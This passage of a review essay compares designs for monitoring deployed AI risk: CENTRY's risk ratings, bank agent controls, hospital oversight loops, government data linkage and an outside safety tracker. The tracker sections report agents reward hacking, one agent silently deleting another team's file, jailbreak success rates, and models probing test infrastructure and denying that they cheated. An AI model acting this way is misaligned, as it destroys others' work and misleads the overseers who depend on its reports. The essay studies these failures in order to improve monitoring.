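2. It calculates the "surprise", −ln p, where p is the probability it had given to what then happened.
3. It updates its estimates of the hidden states and converts each of the three risk states into a rating between 0 and 1.
4. If a rating is above its threshold, it changes the matching part of the system.
5. It adjusts its own predictions in the light of the exchange.

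A high surprise score can prompt an investigation, but only the ratings lead to a change in the system, because how unusual an answer is does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is.

CENTRY learns to link behaviour to causes from past cases in which investigators had evidence of the cause. For example, engineers might have switched off an unreliable source and found that the odd answers stopped. New cases join the collection only after later evidence supports the explanation, so that CENTRY does not learn from its own guesses.

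Banerjee and Raju illustrate the design with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. A clinician asks about combining two drugs, and the assistant replies, "No special review or monitoring is needed." It gives a more cautious answer 96% of the time, so the surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.22, which is above the 2.5 limit that triggers an investigation. CENTRY estimates the hidden state for data at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is the probability that this state is above zero, which is 0.977 and exceeds the threshold of 0.3. The ratings for hardware and the model are 0.011 and 0.036, below their thresholds of 0.2.

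Because the data rating is also above 0.9, CENTRY applies the strictest available response. It disables a poorly sourced collection of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. The forecast data rating then falls to 0.02.

Every number in this example is invented, including the effect of the response, so the fall to 0.02 is an assumption, not a result. The rating of 0.977 is not the probability that a patient will be harmed. A hospital would first have to establish how the hidden state relates to actual harm. The rating also appears after a single odd answer, so the example does not show evidence building up slowly, which the design depends on.

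The paper's 28 theorems are all conditional. The main safety guarantee is that all three risks will stay within budget for a chosen number of future steps with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that CENTRY's estimates of the chance of exceeding each budget are accurate to within a known margin and its interventions can keep those estimates low enough. If δ is 5% and the period is ten steps, an even split allows each risk a 5%/30, or 0.17%, chance of exceeding its budget at each step.

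Another theorem limits the chance of a false alarm at any given step to ½ × e^(−d²/2), if the estimate is normally distributed and the alarm level is d standard deviations above the estimate's usual value. The limit is 6.8% at two standard deviations and 0.6% at three. There is also a limit on the expected detection delay, but its proof assumes that CENTRY is told when the hidden state's behavior changed and by how much, and finding this out is most of the problem in practice.

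The biggest gap for assessing external risk is the deployment context. Banerjee and Raju call their three sources "a deliberately restricted first approximation" and say others could be added, such as the setting, human oversight, outside tools and other AI systems. In the basic version, if the number of users tripled but each conversation looked the same, the expected harm could triple without changing any of the three ratings.

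Banerjee and Raju also acknowledge that they have not yet tested CENTRY on a large AI system or a benchmark. They suggest a sensible first experiment, making one component worse on purpose and checking that its rating rises while the others stay fairly steady.

### Two triggers for a bank's AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explicitly accounts for attackers. This preliminary paper, by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, adapts banks' model risk management to AI agents, which regulators' revised guidance does not cover. For a single agent, it defines expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", or how much the agent can reach when it fails.

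Before deployment, a bank would choose controls such as limits on permissions, human review, ways to reverse an action, and a kill switch. Afterwards it would compare the three factors with the values it had assumed. Two kinds of event would also require action:

- If the version of the underlying model changes, the bank validates the agent again, because an update can alter all three factors at once. Changes to prompts and tools can have the same effect.
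- If a new class of attack appears, the bank adds it to the attacks it plans for and recalculates how strong its controls must be.

For harm that a control can gradually reduce, the recalculation is simple. Let H be the average loss in the worst cases, under the most damaging attack that the bank has decided to plan for. A control of strength c reduces it to H × e^(−λc), where λ is the control's effectiveness. If the bank tolerates a loss of B, it needs:

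c = ln(H/B) / λ

With invented figures of $10,000 for H, $2,500 for B and 1 for λ, the required strength is 1.39, which removes 75% of the loss. If criminals then invent an attack that raises H to $40,000, the required strength doubles to 2.77, which removes about 94%. The bank then has a reason to act and a target strength, even though the agent is the same and its error rate may not have changed.

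Nagaraj and Lee prove that if an agent can do intolerable, irreversible harm, better detection cannot replace prevention, such as taking away the agent's permission to make the payment. Their proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action in time. They concede that review can partly replace prevention if it blocks some of these actions. The result therefore depends on how a bank arranges its controls and does not apply to every agent.

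*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's update can make a bank's validation out of date without going through the bank's process for approving changes. The cheap endpoint tests that detect silent changes in language models could alert the bank to these updates. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) would also require fresh authorisation when the sequence of steps linking the agents changes or an outside interface alters the controls on what they can do. If a provider will not share enough information for the bank to reconstruct an agent's actions, the paper recommends giving the agent less to do or running a model locally.

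There is no equally easy test for a change in attackers. A bank would have to learn of it from threat reports, its own red team or an attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests writing down the assumptions behind a risk model, such as how often criminals try a given scheme and how much expertise each step takes. Someone can then check whether each assumption still holds. The report lists possible triggers, including a documented new attack campaign, a much more capable model, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption.

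Nagaraj and Lee have not tried their design at a bank, and all their numbers are illustrative. They describe calibration as the central unsolved problem. Records of past attacks are thin, and a competent attacker will deliberately do something the records do not predict.

### Keeping the signal and the judgement apart

In a hospital, people can connect signs of drift to patient harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and other fields.

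| Step | For one patient | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A radiologist notices a wrong result | A clinical safety officer follows error trends on a dashboard |
| Assess risk | The radiologist judges that the error endangers the patient | The safety officer considers how many patients may get too much or too little treatment |
| Decide | The radiologist overrides the tool | A governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients |
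| Intervene | The radiologist corrects the report | The clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected uses and tells the vendor |

Monitoring and risk assessment are separate steps because the same signal can accompany very different levels of risk. If the tool makes ten errors in January and ten in February, the dashboard shows no change. But if January's errors were false alarms and February's were missed bleeds, the hospital should probably restrict the tool at once.

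The framework also has a compliance layer, in which an officer might, for example, use patients' reports to require the developer to retrain the model. Each layer can pass a problem to another that has the authority to fix it. Gaube and colleagues warn that making an overseer responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it creates only an illusion of control.

They turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed that two official overseers could leave a gap in responsibility between them. This is evidence that the template helps people plan oversight. But Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as lowering the probability and severity of harm, and the exercises measured neither.

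Results will probably be disappointing in some workplaces, because people are bad at watching a screen for hours when little happens, and productivity targets can encourage them to accept the AI's output quickly. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems made of many agents. The hospital's dashboard would also miss risks that arise elsewhere, such as criminals finding a new way to attack the tool's supplier.

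### Connecting what different organisations know

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* leaves drift to developers and clinical safety to hospitals, and stresses that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. A vendor that hears about a problem from one hospital cannot tell whether others have it too. Use can also drift while the users and the model stay the same, because people change how they phrase their questions and what they expect as they gain experience with the model. The developer may see the new questions but not what happened to the patients, which only the hospital sees.

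In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should link three kinds of information: how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Governments could start by asking for data on total use, use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and how often applications give a model tools such as a web browser.

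Suppose, for example, that a health regulator hears of 40 cases of harmful medical advice from chatbots in one quarter and 60 in the next. If it also learns that medical conversations rose from 20 million to 60 million, it can work out that the rate halved, from two cases per million to one. A regulator that counts only incidents would miss that the average conversation became safer, and a developer that tracks only the rate would miss that total harm grew by half.

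Linked totals do not prove that the advice caused the harm. Regional figures would help, because researchers could compare places where people started using a service early with places where they started late. They would still have to rule out other differences between the regions as the cause.

Stein and colleagues suggest that officials start by collecting public reports of harm, then add voluntary or compulsory data requests to companies as they learn which data are useful. Voluntary requests are quicker to set up, but the companies that cooperate may not be typical. As an example of compulsory requests, they cite a British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to supply specific data. Companies that host models can provide usage figures fairly easily, but the data would still miss open-weight models run on private machines.

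The evidence for this design comes from other industries. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. They also report that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that collecting data achieves little unless someone has the means to act on it. Europe and California have since required AI developers to do some reporting, but neither connects all three kinds of information as Stein and colleagues propose.

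### Outside trackers

Governments and customers can also compare models using an independent organisation's tests. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public safety data come from developers' own evaluations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some benchmarks test safeguards, for example by measuring how often a single attempt to jailbreak a model for help with chemical weapons succeeds. The success rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

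The tracker's test of "reward hacking" measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

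Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Differences this large can help a company choose an agent, but the rates are not estimates of harm. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. Deleting a colleague's file also counts the same as a trivial shortcut. The total amount of cheating also depends on how much each model is used. If the test rates carried over to real work, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat in 628,000 of a million tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 800,000 of 100 million.

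The rates may not apply to other set-ups, because cheating depends heavily on the set-up. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of them. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, whereas Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts when models received no warning. A customer's instructions and tools could therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

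Other outside testing supports the broad finding that cheating is common. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. So a company cannot rely on asking an agent whether it did the job properly.

Some also argue that a test rate is an early warning. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the view that minor cheating signals worse behaviour when more is at stake. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high rate is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but it does not show how many serious incidents to expect.

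### What would each design catch?

The table compares the designs in three situations: answers get worse, safeguards weaken, or attackers' methods improve while the model stays the same. The entries are judgements based on how each design works, since nobody has run the designs side by side.

| Design | Quality falls | Safeguards weaken | Attackers improve | Tried in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
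| CENTRY | Likely, if the answers become unusual | Possible, if the behaviour resembles known cases | Only if it shows in the system's own conversations | No |
| Two triggers in finance | Likely after a version change, or if harm rises | Likely after a version change, or if harm rises | Yes, once someone identifies the new attack | No |
| Human oversight framework | Likely, if specialists check the output | Only if someone has the job of testing them | Only with information from outside | As a planning exercise in four fields |
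| Connected government data | Slowly, through incidents | Slowly, through incidents | Possible, if victims' reports mention AI | Similar schemes exist in other industries |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Not its purpose | Likely for new models, but older ones need retesting | Possible, if it tries new attacks on older models | Yes, on test tasks |

The designs are weakest when attackers improve. CENTRY would detect an attack only if it passed through the monitored system, and even then could attribute it only to the data, the hardware or the model. Gray Swan holds public competitions to find new attacks, which should help. But it runs its benchmarks on each new release, so a customer using an older model would need to know whether anyone had tested newer attacks on it.

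Each design could use information from the others to fill its gaps. A bank could use an endpoint test to detect a version change, and new jailbreaks listed by a tracker to decide when to recalculate its controls. A hospital's safety officer could use national incident data to judge whether a local error was part of a pattern. But each extra source adds work, and someone needs the authority to act on all of them.

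### Cost, privacy, false precision and gaming

Repeating a risk assessment after every change could be too expensive for a small company, but unannounced version changes may be rarer than this concern implies. In two studies, Chauvin and colleagues detected changes at rates equivalent to about 0.6 and 2.4 per language-model endpoint a year, or one every five to 20 months. Announced updates would add to that, but a quick test could show which need a full assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that reassessing only on a fixed schedule wastes effort when little has changed and is too slow when a lot has. It is harder to say who should pay. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, while independent monitors need money and access.

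Privacy is a serious problem when connecting conversations with outcomes. If a hospital matched a patient's records with questions the patient had asked a chatbot at home, it could learn things the patient had told nobody. Much of the data Stein and colleagues want governments to collect is less intrusive because it consists of totals by industry, region or purpose. Totals are enough to calculate a rate, but not to establish whether bad advice harmed a particular person. Researchers could investigate individual harm by studying a smaller group of people who agree to share their conversations. Companies may still object that usage figures reveal their markets to competitors, and criminals could learn new methods from detailed incident reports, so some of the data would have to stay with the regulator.

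A rating such as 0.977 depends on many assumptions, even though it can look like a measurement. The guarantees in CENTRY are especially hard to check. By the rule of three, confirming that one source has no more than a 0.17% chance of exceeding its budget would take about 1,800 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can observe the hidden risk, so nobody can tell whether a trial failed. The best defence of such numbers is that they make the assumptions visible and that testing can improve them. If a hospital finds that only half of the cases rated around 0.9 involved faulty data, it knows that the ratings are too high. Nagaraj and Lee also tell readers not to draw quantitative conclusions about any real system from their figures.

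Once a score affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to improve the score without reducing the risk. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer can still train a model on similar tasks. Nagaraj and Lee recommend tests that resemble real use, which models would find harder to recognise as tests. Kouremetis found that after stricter instructions, models searched online for answers less and probed the test's infrastructure more, so a check for one kind of cheating could miss the other. Comparing the score with evidence from real use makes the score harder to game. If a model's cheating rate falls on the tracker but stays the same in customers' logs, the developer has probably trained it for the test.
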